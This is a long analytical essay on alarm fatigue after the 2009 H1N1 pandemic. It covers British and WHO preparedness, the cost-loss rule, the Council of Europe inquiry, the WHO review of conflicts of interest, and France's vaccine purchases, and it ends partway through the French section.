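# Alarm fatigue after the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, and whether AI warnings risk the same

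## The 2009 pandemic and the meaning of alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue is a weaker response to warnings after earlier ones seemed not to come true. The term comes from hospitals, where staff stop reacting to monitor alarms because they hear them all day, most of which require no action. Many public health writers see the same pattern after the 2009 influenza pandemic. Governments had prepared for a deadly virus, but most patients recovered within a week. Parliamentarians and journalists then accused the health authorities of exaggeration and waste. These writers argue that the backlash left countries less ready for Ebola in 2014 and COVID-19 in 2020. Warnings that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is close now raise a similar worry that people may disregard a correct warning if earlier ones prove wrong.

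### From bird flu to phase 6

Governments had prepared with a different virus in mind. H5N1, a bird flu virus, first appeared in humans in 1997 and re-emerged in late 2003. It seldom spread between people, but more than half of those known to have caught it died. In *Pandemic Preparedness and Response*, Fineberg (2014) traced the fears of 2009 to that fatality rate. He wrote that health authorities expected the next pandemic virus to kill on a large scale, and that the World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations, said so on its website. Harvey Fineberg chaired the committee that reviewed the WHO's conduct in 2009, so he knew the material well but also had his own conclusions to defend.

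By spring 2009, 74 countries had a national influenza plan, and Britain's was one of the most thorough. Deirdre Hine, a former chief medical officer for Wales, reviewed the British response at the request of the country's four health ministers. Her report, *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010), describes how the plan was developed. A ministerial committee on pandemic influenza first met in December 2005. More than 5,000 people took part in an exercise to test the arrangements in January and February 2007, and the government published a national framework that November. It provided for antiviral drugs for half the population and contracts for enough vaccine to cover everyone. Under the framework, borders would stay open and public gatherings would go ahead. Its worst case was 750,000 additional deaths. In 2008 the government ranked an influenza pandemic first among the risks facing the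 country.

The WHO had two separate ways to raise an international alarm by then. The first came from the International Health Regulations (IHR), binding rules on how countries and the WHO report and respond to health emergencies, which states revised in 2005 and which took effect in 2007. Under the IHR, the WHO's Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) on the advice of an Emergency Committee of outside experts. The second was a six-phase scale for influenza alone. Phase 4 meant that a new virus could sustain outbreaks in a community, phase 5 that it was doing so in at least two countries of one WHO region, and phase 6 that it had taken hold in a second region as well. The scale measured how widely the virus had spread, not how ill it made people, which later led to a dispute over whether the WHO had changed its definition of a pandemic.

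The new virus was an H1N1 strain with genes from pig, bird and human influenza. Its first laboratory-confirmed cases appeared in Mexico in February and March 2009, and by mid-April American laboratories had confirmed cases in California. On 25 April the WHO declared its first public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). It raised its pandemic alert to phase 4 on 27 April and to phase 5 two days later. By 9 June, 73 countries had reported more than 26,000 confirmed cases, and on 11 June the WHO declared phase 6. Infections in the northern hemisphere ran high through the summer, when influenza normally disappears, and higher still in the colder months. On 10 August 2010 the WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan, announced that the pandemic was over.

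The first reports from Mexico were frightening. When British ministers met on 27 April, they had reports of 149 deaths among 878 cases, or 17%, although laboratories had so far linked only 18 of the deaths to H1N1. Of 899 hospital patients whom doctors followed in Mexico, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those died. Early figures like these tend to overstate the danger of a virus, because doctors notice the sickest patients first. Nobody in 2009 knew how many cases to divide the deaths by, because many infected people had no symptoms and never went to a clinic. By 19 May, Britain's scientific advisers thought the true fatality rate was towards the lower end of a range from 0.2% to 1.4%. Their data were still incomplete, but evidence that the virus was milder was growing about three weeks before phase 6.

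### Deaths expected and deaths counted

The best-remembered number of the British pandemic is 65,000 deaths. England's chief medical officer cited it on 16 July 2009 as a "reasonable worst case", which is a planning figure for the worst outcome considered plausible, not a forecast. Hine found that the chief medical officer had taken great care to explain this to journalists and that some reported it properly, but that people still got the impression the government was predicting 65,000 deaths. The misreading reached official documents. Flynn (2010), in *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic*, wrote that the Department of Health had announced 65,000 deaths "to be expected". Paul Flynn was a British member of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), a body of national parliamentarians from what were then 47 states. His report was the most prominent attack on the handling of the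 pandemic.

Officials bear part of the blame for the confusion. Several of the people whom Hine interviewed thought the phrase "reasonable worst case" was misleading, since "reasonable" suggests a fairly likely outcome. The planners had also built the figure by taking a pessimistic value for every quantity, such as the share of people who fall ill and the share of the sick who die. Each value may be plausible, but the combination is very unlikely. If four such values each had a one in ten chance of being that bad, and if they were independent, the chance of all four together would be one in 10,000. Real values are not independent, so this example exaggerates the effect, but the combination is still less likely than any one of the values alone. The government also had better numbers. According to Hine, its modellers forecast the second wave very accurately from the end of the first, but ministers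 never used those forecasts in public because attention stayed on the planning figures.

The government cut its planning figure in steps, and by early 2010 it was 1,000 deaths, according to Flynn. The known British death toll on 18 March 2010 was 457, so the July figure, if read as a prediction, was more than 140 times too high.

Countries worldwide reported 18,449 laboratory-confirmed deaths to the WHO. In 2012 a team led by Fatimah Dawood of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that the virus had killed about 284,000 people in its first twelve months, some fifteen times the confirmed count, with a range from roughly 150,000 to 575,000. A death enters the confirmed count only if the patient reaches a clinic, someone takes a swab, a laboratory has the right test and someone reports the result to the WHO. Most of the estimated deaths occurred in Africa and Southeast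 Asia, where many of the sick had no access to health facilities. Modellers estimate how many people fell ill and what share of them died. For countries with poor records they must extrapolate from countries with good ones, which is why the top of the range is almost four times the bottom.

Some modelled figures are lower. Fineberg gave the range from Dawood's study as 105,700 to 395,600 deaths. That range covers only respiratory deaths, while the larger total also includes deaths from heart disease. He also cited a second team's range of 123,000 to 203,000. All of these figures are consistent with his summary that the pandemic killed about as many people as a relatively mild year of seasonal influenza.

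Even so, the pandemic could reasonably be called grave as well as mild, because it killed more young people than a normal flu season does. Seasonal influenza mostly kills old people. In 2009 people over 60 had some immunity, probably from related viruses that circulated in their youth, and death rates among children, young adults and pregnant women were much higher than in a normal season. Some of the dead had been in good health. Someone who dies at 30 loses about fifty years of expected life, compared with fewer than ten for someone who dies at 80, so a similar number of deaths meant more years of life lost than in a typical season. The higher death rates among the young do not mean that the virus was unusually dangerous to each person who caught it. American researchers reported in the medical journal *JAMA* in September 2010 that 1.5% of children with the new strain went into hospital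 within 30 days, compared with 3.7% and 3.1% for two seasonal strains. More young people probably died because the new virus infected far more of them than seasonal strains do.

### Contracts and plans for a severe virus

A sleeping contract is a vaccine purchase agreement that a government signs in advance and that takes effect when the WHO declares a pandemic. Several European states signed such contracts in 2006 and 2007, after the bird flu scare, to reserve a place in the queue for vaccine. Manufacturers cannot make a vaccine against a new strain until the strain exists, and growing it in eggs, the usual method, is often too slow for the first wave. World capacity in those years covered less than a third of the population, so a government that waited to see how severe a virus was would have found the production already sold.

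The weakness was that the contracts came into force at Phase 6, which recorded only that a virus had spread between regions. British ministers expected the declaration mainly to affect vaccine production, because manufacturers would switch from seasonal to pandemic vaccine. The British contracts allowed for between 30 million and 132 million doses, and the upper figure was enough to vaccinate everyone twice. Once the government had settled on a quantity, it had less flexibility. Hine recorded that one of its two suppliers, Baxter, accepted a clause that let the government withdraw, but the other, GlaxoSmithKline, refused one. When a single dose proved to be enough, governments that had ordered two per person held contracts for twice what they needed, and France became the best-known case. Hine still judged such agreements valuable and asked only that future ones leave the quantity open for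 longer.

The problem went beyond vaccine. Planners had designed their measures for a virus like H5N1 and tied them to the WHO's phases, so a rise in phase set off the whole programme. Flynn quoted Klaus Stöhr, who ran the WHO's pandemic preparedness until 2007, as saying that phase 6 was supposed to make governments start their plans "whether they thought it was urgent or not". Nobody in Britain had worked out beforehand when to stop a measure. The country spent its first two months on what it called containment. Health workers swabbed suspected cases, traced their contacts, gave antivirals to people who were not ill and at first met every direct flight from Mexico. In late May the scientific advisers supported a narrower use of antivirals in schools, where many children had reported side effects and many had not finished the course. Ministers kept the policy because cases might still rise.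 They relented on 10 June, by which time the work had become unsustainable.

The sociologists Bourrier and Deml (2022), in *The Legacy of the Pandemic Preparedness Regime*, found the same pattern in other countries. The plans helped organisations coordinate, but people had trouble leaving the worst-case logic behind and eventually set the plans aside because they called for action on the scale of a severe crisis. British ministers did show some flexibility. On 30 April 2009 they considered mass school closures, limits on transport and advice against large gatherings, and decided that none of them was necessary. Hine complained that ministers never deliberately chose between resourcing for the worst case and resourcing for the most likely one while they watched events.

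### Four routes from backlash to weaker preparedness

A warning is unfulfilled if the event did not happen, or was milder than expected, whether or not the warning was justified at the time. The bird flu warnings fit this definition, but not entirely, because a pandemic did come within a few years. It was caused by a different virus and killed far fewer people than the planners had provided for. It also came from Mexico, whereas the British framework had named Southeast Asia, the Middle East and Africa as the most likely sources.

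People who speak of alarm fatigue often conflate several effects of an unfulfilled warning. The narrowest is the cry-wolf effect, in which people comply less with a warning because earlier ones were false. Psychologists can measure it in experiments. The broader claim about 2009 is that the backlash weakened preparedness. It could have done so through public disbelief, political penalties, institutional caution, or cutbacks, and each of these requires different evidence.

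Public disbelief means that people stop believing or following warnings. Surveys or records of behaviour from before and after the backlash would show it, especially if trust fell furthest among those who felt misled in 2009. Low vaccine uptake during the pandemic is weaker evidence. According to Flynn, only about 10% of the population in countries such as Germany, France and Italy had taken the vaccine by December 2009, which he attributed to doubts about its effectiveness and fear of side effects. Those people were responding to the current warning and vaccine, whereas alarm fatigue would affect how they responded to the next warning.

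A political penalty exists when officials learn that they will be punished more for over-preparing than for under-preparing. Evidence of one would include inquiries into those who bought too much and damage to their careers. Stronger evidence would be a document or testimony in which a minister or civil servant cites 2009 as a reason for buying less. Flynn worried about the opposite pressure. He described decision-makers who choose what protects them from accusation over what is best, and in the summer of 2009 that meant ordering generously. The political penalty claim is that after 2010 the safe choice for officials was to order little.

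Institutional caution is when the body that issues warnings delays or softens the next one. To test for it, researchers could compare the date an outbreak met the criteria for a PHEIC with the date the WHO declared it, and search internal documents for evidence that officials feared a repeat of 2009. A delay without such evidence proves little, because information from an outbreak arrives slowly and governments have trade and tourism reasons to argue against a declaration.

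Retrenchment, the cutting of emergency budgets, staff or stockpiles, is the easiest of the four to document but the hardest to attribute. The recession that began in 2008 would have brought cuts even without a pandemic. Stockpiled supplies also expire, and governments change their policies for unrelated reasons, such as a new view of whether the state or employers should store masks. To attribute the cuts to the backlash, we would want evidence that they began after it, were deeper than cuts to comparable services, and were deepest where the dispute over 2009 had been fiercest.

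Much of the literature does not separate these causes. Bourrier and Deml attributed the lack of preparedness for COVID-19 to a combination of criticism of the H1N1 response, "pandemic fatigue" and austerity after 2008. They worked from a purposive selection of mainly social-science writing, and they offered the influence of 2009 on the first months of 2020 as a hypothesis. The hypothesis is plausible, but listing the causes together does not show how much each one mattered. If austerity alone would have emptied the stockpiles, alarm fatigue explains very little.

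### When preparing is the right decision

The charge of exaggeration usually rests on the assumption that a warning which does not come true was a mistake. The cost-loss rule, a simple result in decision theory, is enough to show that this does not follow. Suppose that preparing costs C whatever happens, and that if the event comes, preparation averts a loss of L. Let p be the probability of the event. A government that does nothing can expect to lose p × L on average, and one that prepares pays C. Preparing is the better choice when p × L is greater than C, that is, when

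p > C / L.

If C = 1 and L = 20, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. If the experts put the probability at 10%, doing nothing costs 2 on average and preparing costs 1, so the government should prepare. Yet nine in ten such warnings will go unfulfilled. If the warnings are independent of each other, the chance that five in a row go unfulfilled is 0.9⁵, or 59%. A government that followed the rule perfectly would therefore, more often than not, prepare for the first five warnings without averting any loss. Over a hundred warnings, it would spend 100 and avert about 200 in losses.

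British officials had done a calculation of this kind before 2009. They valued a life saved at £1.6 million, added the savings from fewer hospital stays and less lost work, and compared the total with the price of drugs and vaccines. The benefits generally far exceeded the costs. An economic review for Hine found the method robust, and she concluded that the case for preparing still stood after the pandemic, even though the actual benefits had been smaller. She also noted that the result was vulnerable because it depended on how many deaths the countermeasures would prevent in a severe outbreak, which one mild pandemic could not confirm or refute. Fineberg was blunter, writing "We were lucky this time" in his preface to WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011).

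An unfulfilled warning was an error only if the probability was below C/L on the information available at the time, or if someone kept acting on an old probability after better information had arrived. The second criticism of the 2009 response is stronger than the first. The rule applies to each decision separately, so a vaccine order that was sensible in May, when nobody could rule out a lethal virus, might not have been sensible in October. If the contract has no break clause, the buyer cannot reconsider the order later.

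A failed warning also provides some evidence about its source. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a source's warnings come true one time in ten or one time in a hundred. After one unfulfilled warning, the observer should lower the probability of the one-in-ten rate only slightly, from 50% to 48%. After five, that probability is 38%, and the average chance that the next warning comes true has fallen from 5.5% to 4.4%, just below the 5% threshold. Paying less attention can therefore be reasonable after a long run of failures, but it almost never is after a single one, such as 2009.

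The rule also leaves out alarm fatigue. If each unfulfilled warning does damage worth F, because people or officials respond less well to the next one, then acting on a warning costs C + (1 − p) × F on average. If F is 1, the same as the cost of preparing, the threshold in the example rises from 5% to 9.5%. A government facing a 10% risk should then still prepare, but not if F is above about 1.1.

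## The Council of Europe inquiry and the WHO's defence

The cost-loss rule assumes that whoever gives a warning is trying to get the probability right. In 2010 the WHO's critics disputed this, alleging that drug companies had distorted its advice, which is a more serious charge than misjudging a virus. A government that believes the allegation has reason to discount the next warning too, however good the evidence behind it.

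### From "faked pandemics" to a resolution

Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor and epidemiologist, set off the inquiry shortly before he left PACE. In *Faked Pandemics* (Wodarg, Aburto Baselga and colleagues, 2009), a motion dated 18 December 2009, he and 13 other members alleged that drug companies had influenced scientists and health agencies to alarm governments, in order to sell patented drugs and vaccines. They said governments had then squandered scarce money and exposed millions of healthy people to insufficiently tested vaccines. The motion carried a note that the Assembly had not discussed it and that it committed only its signatories. One of them was Paul Flynn, whom the Assembly's health committee then chose to lead the inquiry.

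The motion came at a good time for its sponsors. CIDRAP News' *Health officials, experts reject 'false pandemic' charges* reported that Britain, France and Germany were cutting their vaccine orders that January because flu was receding and they had doses to spare. Wodarg spoke of "one of the greatest medicine scandals of the century". The trade press repeated the phrase, and PharmaTimes did so under the headline *EU to probe pharma over "false pandemic"*, which confused the Council of Europe with the European Union. On 25 January, Intellectual Property Watch's *WHO Lashes Out As Council Of Europe Preps Hearing On Flu Pandemic* (2010) reported that the WHO had called the allegations "wrong and irresponsible".

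The first hearing took place in Strasbourg the next day. Keiji Fukuda, the WHO Director-General's special adviser on pandemic influenza, and the European vaccine manufacturers answered the charges. Wodarg contended that the virus was no real threat and that this was widely known as early as April 2009, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Under Scrutiny WHO Pharma Attempt To Explain "Dangerous Nonsense" Of Pandemic* (2010). His claim about April is wrong, given the first reports from Mexico. At a second hearing, in Paris on 29 March, the committee heard Tom Jefferson of the Cochrane Collaboration, a network that reviews medical evidence, and Poland's health minister, who had refused to buy the vaccine. On 15 April Flynn and the committee's chair visited the WHO in Geneva, and the WHO replied in writing to 23 questions. The Assembly could ask the WHO for documents but could not compel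 it to produce them.

The committee approved Flynn's report on 4 June, after an exchange with Fiona Godlee, editor of the medical journal *BMJ*, which published its own investigation of the WHO the same day. On 24 June the full Assembly adopted Resolution 1749, PACE's *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010). Its members said they were alarmed by wasted money, distorted health priorities and unjustified fears, and complained that the WHO was highly defensive. In Recommendation 1929, also passed that day, they asked the Council of Europe's governments to start work on a code of good governance in health. The adopted resolution was slightly milder than the draft. The claim that the WHO had "vastly overrated" the seriousness of the pandemic became "vastly overestimated", and the warning that confidence in health advice would "plummet" became "drop". PACE's press release that day kept the stronger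 words.

The European Parliament had considered an inquiry as well, but decided on 20 May not to set one up.

### The WHO's own review

The WHO had meanwhile started its own review. Its Director-General, Margaret Chan, proposed the review in January 2010, and a committee under Harvey Fineberg first met on 12 April, three days before Flynn came to Geneva. The committee's final report, WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), went to the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the WHO's member states, in May 2011.

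The committee took testimony in sessions open to the press and deliberated in private. It heard from governments, WHO staff, vaccine makers, journalists and three of the WHO's best-known critics, Flynn, Godlee and Jefferson. The WHO gave it free access to internal documents, including confidential legal papers that members could read only after signing non-disclosure agreements. In March 2011 it published its draft conclusions, WHO's *Report of the Review Committee on the Functioning of the International Health Regulations* (2011), for comment, and the main conclusions hardly changed afterwards.

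Critics doubted the review committee's independence from the start, with some reason. The WHO had commissioned the review, and WHO staff wrote the committee's briefing notes. The *BMJ* investigation, *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (Cohen and Carter, 2010), reported that 13 of the committee's 29 members were on the roster of experts from which the WHO had picked its Emergency Committee. One of them, John Mackenzie, chaired the Emergency Committee, so he would have been reviewing his own advice. He later resigned from the review committee and appeared before it as a witness.

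The reviewers were insiders, but they saw papers that Flynn and the journalists never did. Their criticisms of the WHO are especially credible because they had little motive to invent them. Their findings in the WHO's favour are convincing only if their methods could have found a fault had there been one.

### Did the WHO change the definition?

Until early May 2009, the WHO's website described an influenza pandemic as the arrival of a new virus to which people have no immunity, "resulting in epidemics worldwide with enormous numbers of deaths and illness". The WHO replaced this with a description that kept the new virus and the lack of immunity but added that pandemics "can be either mild or severe in the illness and death they cause". Wodarg told the January hearing that only this change had made the declaration possible. A WHO spokeswoman, Nathalie Boudou, said the old definition had been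 an error.

The WHO gave Flynn a different answer. It wrote that it had never defined a pandemic and had only described past ones. It said the texts that mattered were its guidelines for governments, which set out the alert phases, and that it had made no such change to them. Its answers quote those guidelines, so readers can check this claim.

| Text | What made an outbreak a pandemic | Severity |
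|---|---|---|
| Guidelines of 1999 | Several outbreaks in one country and spread to others | Serious illness and death likely in at least one part of the population |
| Guidelines of 2005 | Increased and sustained spread in the general population | No requirement; one of several factors that could be weighed in the phases before a pandemic |
| Website until May 2009 | New virus, no immunity, epidemics worldwide | "Enormous numbers of deaths and illness" |
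| Guidelines of 2009 | Sustained community outbreaks in two WHO regions | No requirement |
| Website from May 2009 | New virus, no immunity, worldwide epidemic | Mild or severe |

The WHO told Flynn that severity had not been a requirement in any of the three guidelines. That is hard to accept for the 1999 guidelines, which referred to serious illness and death. But the requirement was gone by 2005, four years before the new virus appeared, so the WHO could also have declared a pandemic in June 2009 under the 2005 guidelines. It could probably have done so under the 1999 guidelines too, since the virus was plainly dangerous to pregnant women and to some healthy young adults. More than 135 experts contributed to the 2009 guidelines through several international consultations and a public review, which can hardly all have taken place in the days between the first alarm and publication.

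The WHO also showed little sign of hurrying. Flynn himself noted strong evidence that Britain, China, Japan and a dozen other countries had urged it to be very cautious about declaring a pandemic, because they feared panic. The WHO review committee concluded that the organisation had, if anything, delayed declaring phase 6 until nobody could deny that the virus was spreading in several regions.

Wodarg's charge therefore fails, but Flynn's more modest one stands. He argued that rewriting the description of a pandemic while one was approaching was highly inappropriate, even if the WHO had no hidden motive, and that the WHO had not done it openly. The review committee agreed with him on the facts. It found that the WHO had changed its web pages without notice or explanation, and that its reluctance to admit any part in the confusion had fed suspicion of a secret change. The committee still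 thought that spread alone should define a pandemic. It wanted the WHO to measure severity separately, practise doing so in every seasonal epidemic, put numbers on words such as "mild" and "severe", and keep an archive of changes to its website. The WHO later developed such a measure, which *Establishing thresholds and parameters for pandemic influenza severity assessment, Australia* describes.

### Advisers with industry ties

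The *BMJ* investigation was the most carefully documented part of the case against the WHO. Deborah Cohen, an editor at the journal, and Philip Carter of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism looked mostly at advice given years before 2009. Six people prepared the WHO's first pandemic plan, of 1999, in collaboration with the European Scientific Working Group on Influenza. The plan did not mention that Roche and other makers of influenza drugs provided all of the group's funding. Two of the six, one of them a WHO employee, had also taken part in Roche-sponsored events the year before.

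Their main example was a set of 2004 WHO guidelines on vaccines and antiviral drugs. It advised countries thinking of using antivirals in a pandemic to stockpile them in advance, because supplies were so small. Fred Hayden, who wrote that part, confirmed to the journalists that Roche, which makes the antiviral Tamiflu, was paying him for lectures and consultancy at the time. Arnold Monto and Karl Nicholson, who wrote two other annexes, had also received money from drug companies, and both had declared their ties in medical journals. All three experts said or implied that they had filled in the WHO's declaration of interest forms, but the WHO published none of these ties with the guidelines. When Cohen and Carter asked to see the forms, the request went to Chan's office, which refused.

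The year before, the WHO had adopted rules under which experts should, in some circumstances, not take part in work where they had a conflict of interest. Cohen and Carter could not find out whether anyone had applied them.

Governments had bought antivirals worth billions of dollars, but the drugs were less impressive than their sales suggested. Hayden had been a main author of a Roche-sponsored study claiming that Tamiflu cut hospital admissions by 60%, which Cochrane's reviewers later could not verify. In the United States, expert advisers voted 13 to 4 against approving Relenza, a rival drug, but managers at the Food and Drug Administration approved it anyway. According to Michael Elashoff, the agency's statistician on the case, they felt better having something on the market in case of a pandemic. If he is right, worry about a pandemic can lower the standard of evidence even without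 a company's influence.

None of this shows that the advice would have been different without the payments. Companies look for experts who already believe in their products, so ties and favourable opinions tend to occur together even when the ties did not cause the opinions. Establishing bias would require comparing the advice with that of equally qualified people without ties, who are scarce. Nicholson argued that barring everyone with a conflict would deprive the WHO of important new information, much of which companies hold. A proposal from Barbara Mintzes, a pharmacologist whom the journalists consulted, would meet most of this objection by letting the WHO question such experts without giving them a seat on the committee that decides.

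Cohen and Carter went further on 2009, asking whether vaccine makers had supporters on the Emergency Committee who pressed the WHO to declare a pandemic, which would bring the sleeping contracts into force. Chan replied in an open letter on 8 June. "At no time, not for one second, did commercial interests enter my decision-making," she wrote, as quoted by Mara (2010) in *WHO's Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic*. Fukuda had similarly told the January hearing that the WHO guarded against improper interests, but neither denial settles whether commercial interests influenced the decision.

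The dates of the vaccine orders give the WHO a stronger defence. Reporters for the journal *Nature* found that Britain, France and Canada had placed large orders well before the WHO declared phase 6 on 11 June 2009, and Cohen and Carter conceded the point, according to the trade site PharmiWeb. That removes much of the motive for a plot to declare phase 6, but not all of it, because some other countries' contracts did depend on the declaration. Flynn also argued from motive, citing a bank's estimate that vaccine makers would earn 7 to 10 billion dollars from the pandemic. Large profits are a good reason to look for improper influence, but vaccine makers would also have earned them from a pandemic declared without it.

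The WHO review committee questioned WHO staff, advisers and company representatives, read internal and external documents, and found "no evidence of malfeasance". It found no sign of attempted or actual commercial influence on the WHO's decisions and, as far as it could determine, no critic had produced direct evidence of any. The committee thought critics had overlooked a simpler explanation, that public health officials believe in preventing disease and, when unsure, would rather do too much than too little.

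Such a search could have found lobbying, instructions or payments, but it was less suited to finding a shared outlook among people who had worked together for years. Flynn made this point by quoting Fineberg himself, who had written after the 1976 swine flu scare that expert panels drift towards "group think" and overselling, and that scientists from outside the "influenza fraternity" should check their reasoning. When asked what it did about these risks, the WHO referred Flynn to its rules for selecting experts, which call for a balance of regions, sexes and schools of thought.

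There is still no evidence for the allegation that commercial interests corrupted the 2009 declaration, but the WHO's poor handling of conflicts of interest is well established. The review committee faulted the WHO for lacking adequate procedures to disclose and manage conflicts, and recommended that it appoint an ethics officer and publish standards for when a conflict disqualifies someone. Fineberg had been stricter in his interview with the *BMJ*, saying that "revealing is not enough" for experts whose judgement influences policy.

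### The secret Emergency Committee

Before declaring phase 6, Chan took advice from an Emergency Committee on which Mackenzie was the only publicly known member. The WHO said it kept the names secret to protect the members from outside pressure. That is a respectable reason, but the WHO applied it inconsistently. It published the names of its standing vaccine advisers and summaries of their interests, although they were just as exposed to pressure from companies. David Salisbury, who chaired the vaccine group, told Cohen and Carter that the secrecy had hurt his colleagues. Journalists assumed that the vaccine group had given the advice on pandemic levels, and abused its members for a decision they had no part in.

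The journalists independently identified three members of the Emergency Committee. One, Monto, had received $3,000 in speaker's fees in 2009 from GlaxoSmithKline, a maker of pandemic vaccine. The other two worked for public institutes in Japan and Britain and had no personal conflict, although the British institute worked closely with industry because its job included testing vaccines.

The WHO gave way in August 2010 and published the members' names and interests when it declared the pandemic over. Five members and one adviser had declared possible conflicts, and the WHO had judged none of them serious enough to exclude anyone. In a statement issued by PACE (2010), Flynn welcomed the publication and said the experts "got it wrong", though he acknowledged that they had to predict the future from limited data. He wanted the names of such experts made public from the start of any future emergency.

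The WHO's own reviewers agreed almost completely with its accusers on this charge. They thought secrecy was understandable for a committee that meets for a day and then reports, but not for one that advised the WHO for more than a year. Withholding the names had led people to think that the WHO had something to hide. The reviewers proposed that the WHO publish prospective members' names and relationships before appointing them, so that the public can comment. They also found a fault that Flynn had missed, which was that the WHO had consulted only some of the committee about moving from phase 4 to phase 5.

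The names revealed little out of the ordinary. If the WHO had released them in June 2009, it would have faced some awkward questions about a handful of people. Instead it waited fourteen months, which left its critics free to speculate about everyone whose name was withheld.

### Did it overrate the threat?

The charge of exaggeration had the widest appeal because anyone could see that the catastrophe had not come. In Geneva, Flynn cited the WHO's earlier planning, which had called 2 million to 7.4 million deaths a "relatively conservative estimate" for a future pandemic. Laboratories had confirmed about 18,000 deaths from H1N1. The WHO replied that planners need a range to work with, that nobody could have known at the start how low the death rate would be, and that a count of confirmed deaths was not comparable with an estimate. These points are fair, and the estimate also predated the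 virus, so it was not a forecast for H1N1.

Jefferson told the Paris hearing that the epidemic looked bigger than it was, because only 7% to 15% of people with flu symptoms have influenza and surveillance systems seldom distinguish them from the rest. The WHO answered that the share varies by season and place, and that some surveillance during the pandemic had found the new virus in up to 70% of such patients. Jefferson's figure may well be right for an average year, but it does not show how many people had influenza at the height of a wave.

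The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who specialises in how people understand risk, made the better criticism that the WHO had not communicated its uncertainty. He told the *BMJ* that the WHO had no scientific basis for its estimate of 2 billion likely cases, and that it kept to the figure after a mild winter in Australia and New Zealand.

Fukuda's defence amounted to the cost-loss rule. Officials had to make far-reaching decisions while the science was uncertain, and he preferred a moderate pandemic with plenty of vaccine to a severe one with too little. The WHO review committee accepted this and found that severity had remained very uncertain through the middle of 2009, well after countries had to order vaccine. As late as August, the US president's science advisers described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 deaths in the country. The middle of that range was about five times the later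 estimate of US deaths. The WHO was therefore not alone in expecting a more severe pandemic, and its first alarm was reasonable.

Fukuda's defence does not answer Flynn's question, which was why the WHO kept its highest alert after the evidence had shown the pandemic to be mild. Klaus Stöhr, the WHO's former head of pandemic preparedness, thought the WHO had missed the signs from the southern hemisphere during the summer of 2009. The EU's disease control agency wound down its crisis management in January 2010. Fukuda was still warning that month of another possible wave in Europe, and the WHO did not declare the pandemic over until August.

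The WHO protested that it had always called the pandemic moderate, and the record largely supports it. According to *The swine flu vaccine, public attitudes, and researcher interpretations*, a review of research on attitudes to vaccination, the WHO considered the illness about as severe as seasonal flu even when it declared phase 6, except that healthy young people seemed to suffer more. But the public heard "moderate" alongside the highest level of an alert scale that did not measure severity, after months of comparisons with bird flu and the 1918 pandemic. The review committee criticised the WHO for lacking a consistent and understandable measure of severity, and for ending routine press conferences after phase 6, when people most needed to hear that the outlook was changing.

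The charge of "vastly overestimated" is therefore unfair as a verdict on the spring of 2009, but there is a good deal of truth in it as a description of how slowly the WHO corrected the impression it had given.

### "Ill-prepared"

The Assembly thought the world had done too much in response to H1N1. But Fineberg's committee concluded that the world was "ill-prepared to respond to a severe influenza pandemic" or to any comparable emergency, and warned that tens of millions of people could die in one.

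It based this partly on a WHO questionnaire about the IHR, which gave every state until 2012 to build the capacity to detect and report outbreaks. Of 194 states, 128 replied. Only 58% of those had drawn up a plan to meet the requirements, and about 10% (13 countries) said they fully had the capacity. States that did not reply were probably no better off. The IHR also provided no penalty for states that ignored them.

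The vaccine campaign had failed in poor countries, but this received little attention in the European debate. In April 2010, rich countries were disposing of surplus doses while poorer ones were still reporting that they could not get enough, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Committee Examines Undue Influence Coordination In WHO Avian Flu Response* (2010). The WHO eventually sent 78 million doses to 77 countries, after long delays over donations, legal liability and transport.

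The committee's 15 recommendations included an international reserve of health workers and an emergency fund of at least 100 million dollars, because chronic shortages of money severely limited what the WHO could do. The World Health Assembly urged member states to support all 15, according to WHO's *Role of the IHR in the H1N1 Outbreak and Response*. The committee also faulted the WHO for not defending its integrity vigorously enough and for failing to admit that some of the criticism was legitimate. These findings reached the member states almost seventeen months after Wodarg's motion.

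Flynn, the WHO's leading parliamentary critic, also worried about the next pandemic. In 2010 he wrote that health authorities had "cried 'wolf' so often" over bird flu, SARS and swine flu that the public might ignore the next disease, refuse vaccination and die. The Assembly similarly feared that a loss of confidence could be disastrous if a worse disease came, and it called on governments to give the WHO stable funding. However, Flynn had not measured the loss of confidence, and he did not consider how far his own inquiry might add to it.

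In the same report, Flynn also wanted the Assembly to strongly encourage states "to take a more critical stand when it comes to future pandemic warnings". The two positions can be reconciled. If the WHO became open about its experts and its evidence, governments could test its warnings and would have better reason to trust those that passed. But governments can become more sceptical immediately, while an international organisation takes years to reform, and a severe virus might arrive in between. Flynn did not say what evidence should persuade a more critical government to act, or how long it could safely wait for that evidence. The Assembly's final resolution includes the fear of lost confidence and the request for stable funding, but not his advice about future warnings.

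## France: surplus vaccine in 2010, missing masks in 2020

France bought too much vaccine in 2009 and had too few masks in 2020. Many people believe that the scandal over the surplus caused the shortage, but in the same ten years the masks also aged, the government changed its rules on who should store them, and officials managed the stock badly. Roselyne Bachelot, the health minister during the H1N1 pandemic, ordered far more doses than the French wanted, and parliamentarians and journalists ridiculed her for it. Her successors supposedly concluded that buying less was safer, and when COVID-19 arrived the state had about 100 million masks for 67 million people. That would be a clear case of a political penalty, and several of the officials involved have described it under oath.

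### Ninety-four million doses

On 1 July 2020, Bachelot explained her vaccine purchases to the lower house of parliament, which was investigating the response to COVID-19. She had ordered 50 million doses from GlaxoSmithKline, 28 million from Sanofi and 16 million from Novartis to avoid depending on a single maker, according to the transcript (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de Mme Roselyne Bachelot*, 2020). She also bought 50,000 doses from Baxter, which arrived early and went to pregnant women.

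France ordered 94 million doses for about 65 million people because officials expected everyone to need two. The order would cover 47 million people, or about 42 million after an expected 10% wastage. Bachelot assumed that a third of the population would refuse the vaccine even in a serious pandemic, an estimate that drew on opinion polls and on vaccination uptake during local meningitis outbreaks. By her figures, France bought about 1.4 doses per head, while Britain, the Netherlands and Austria bought about two.

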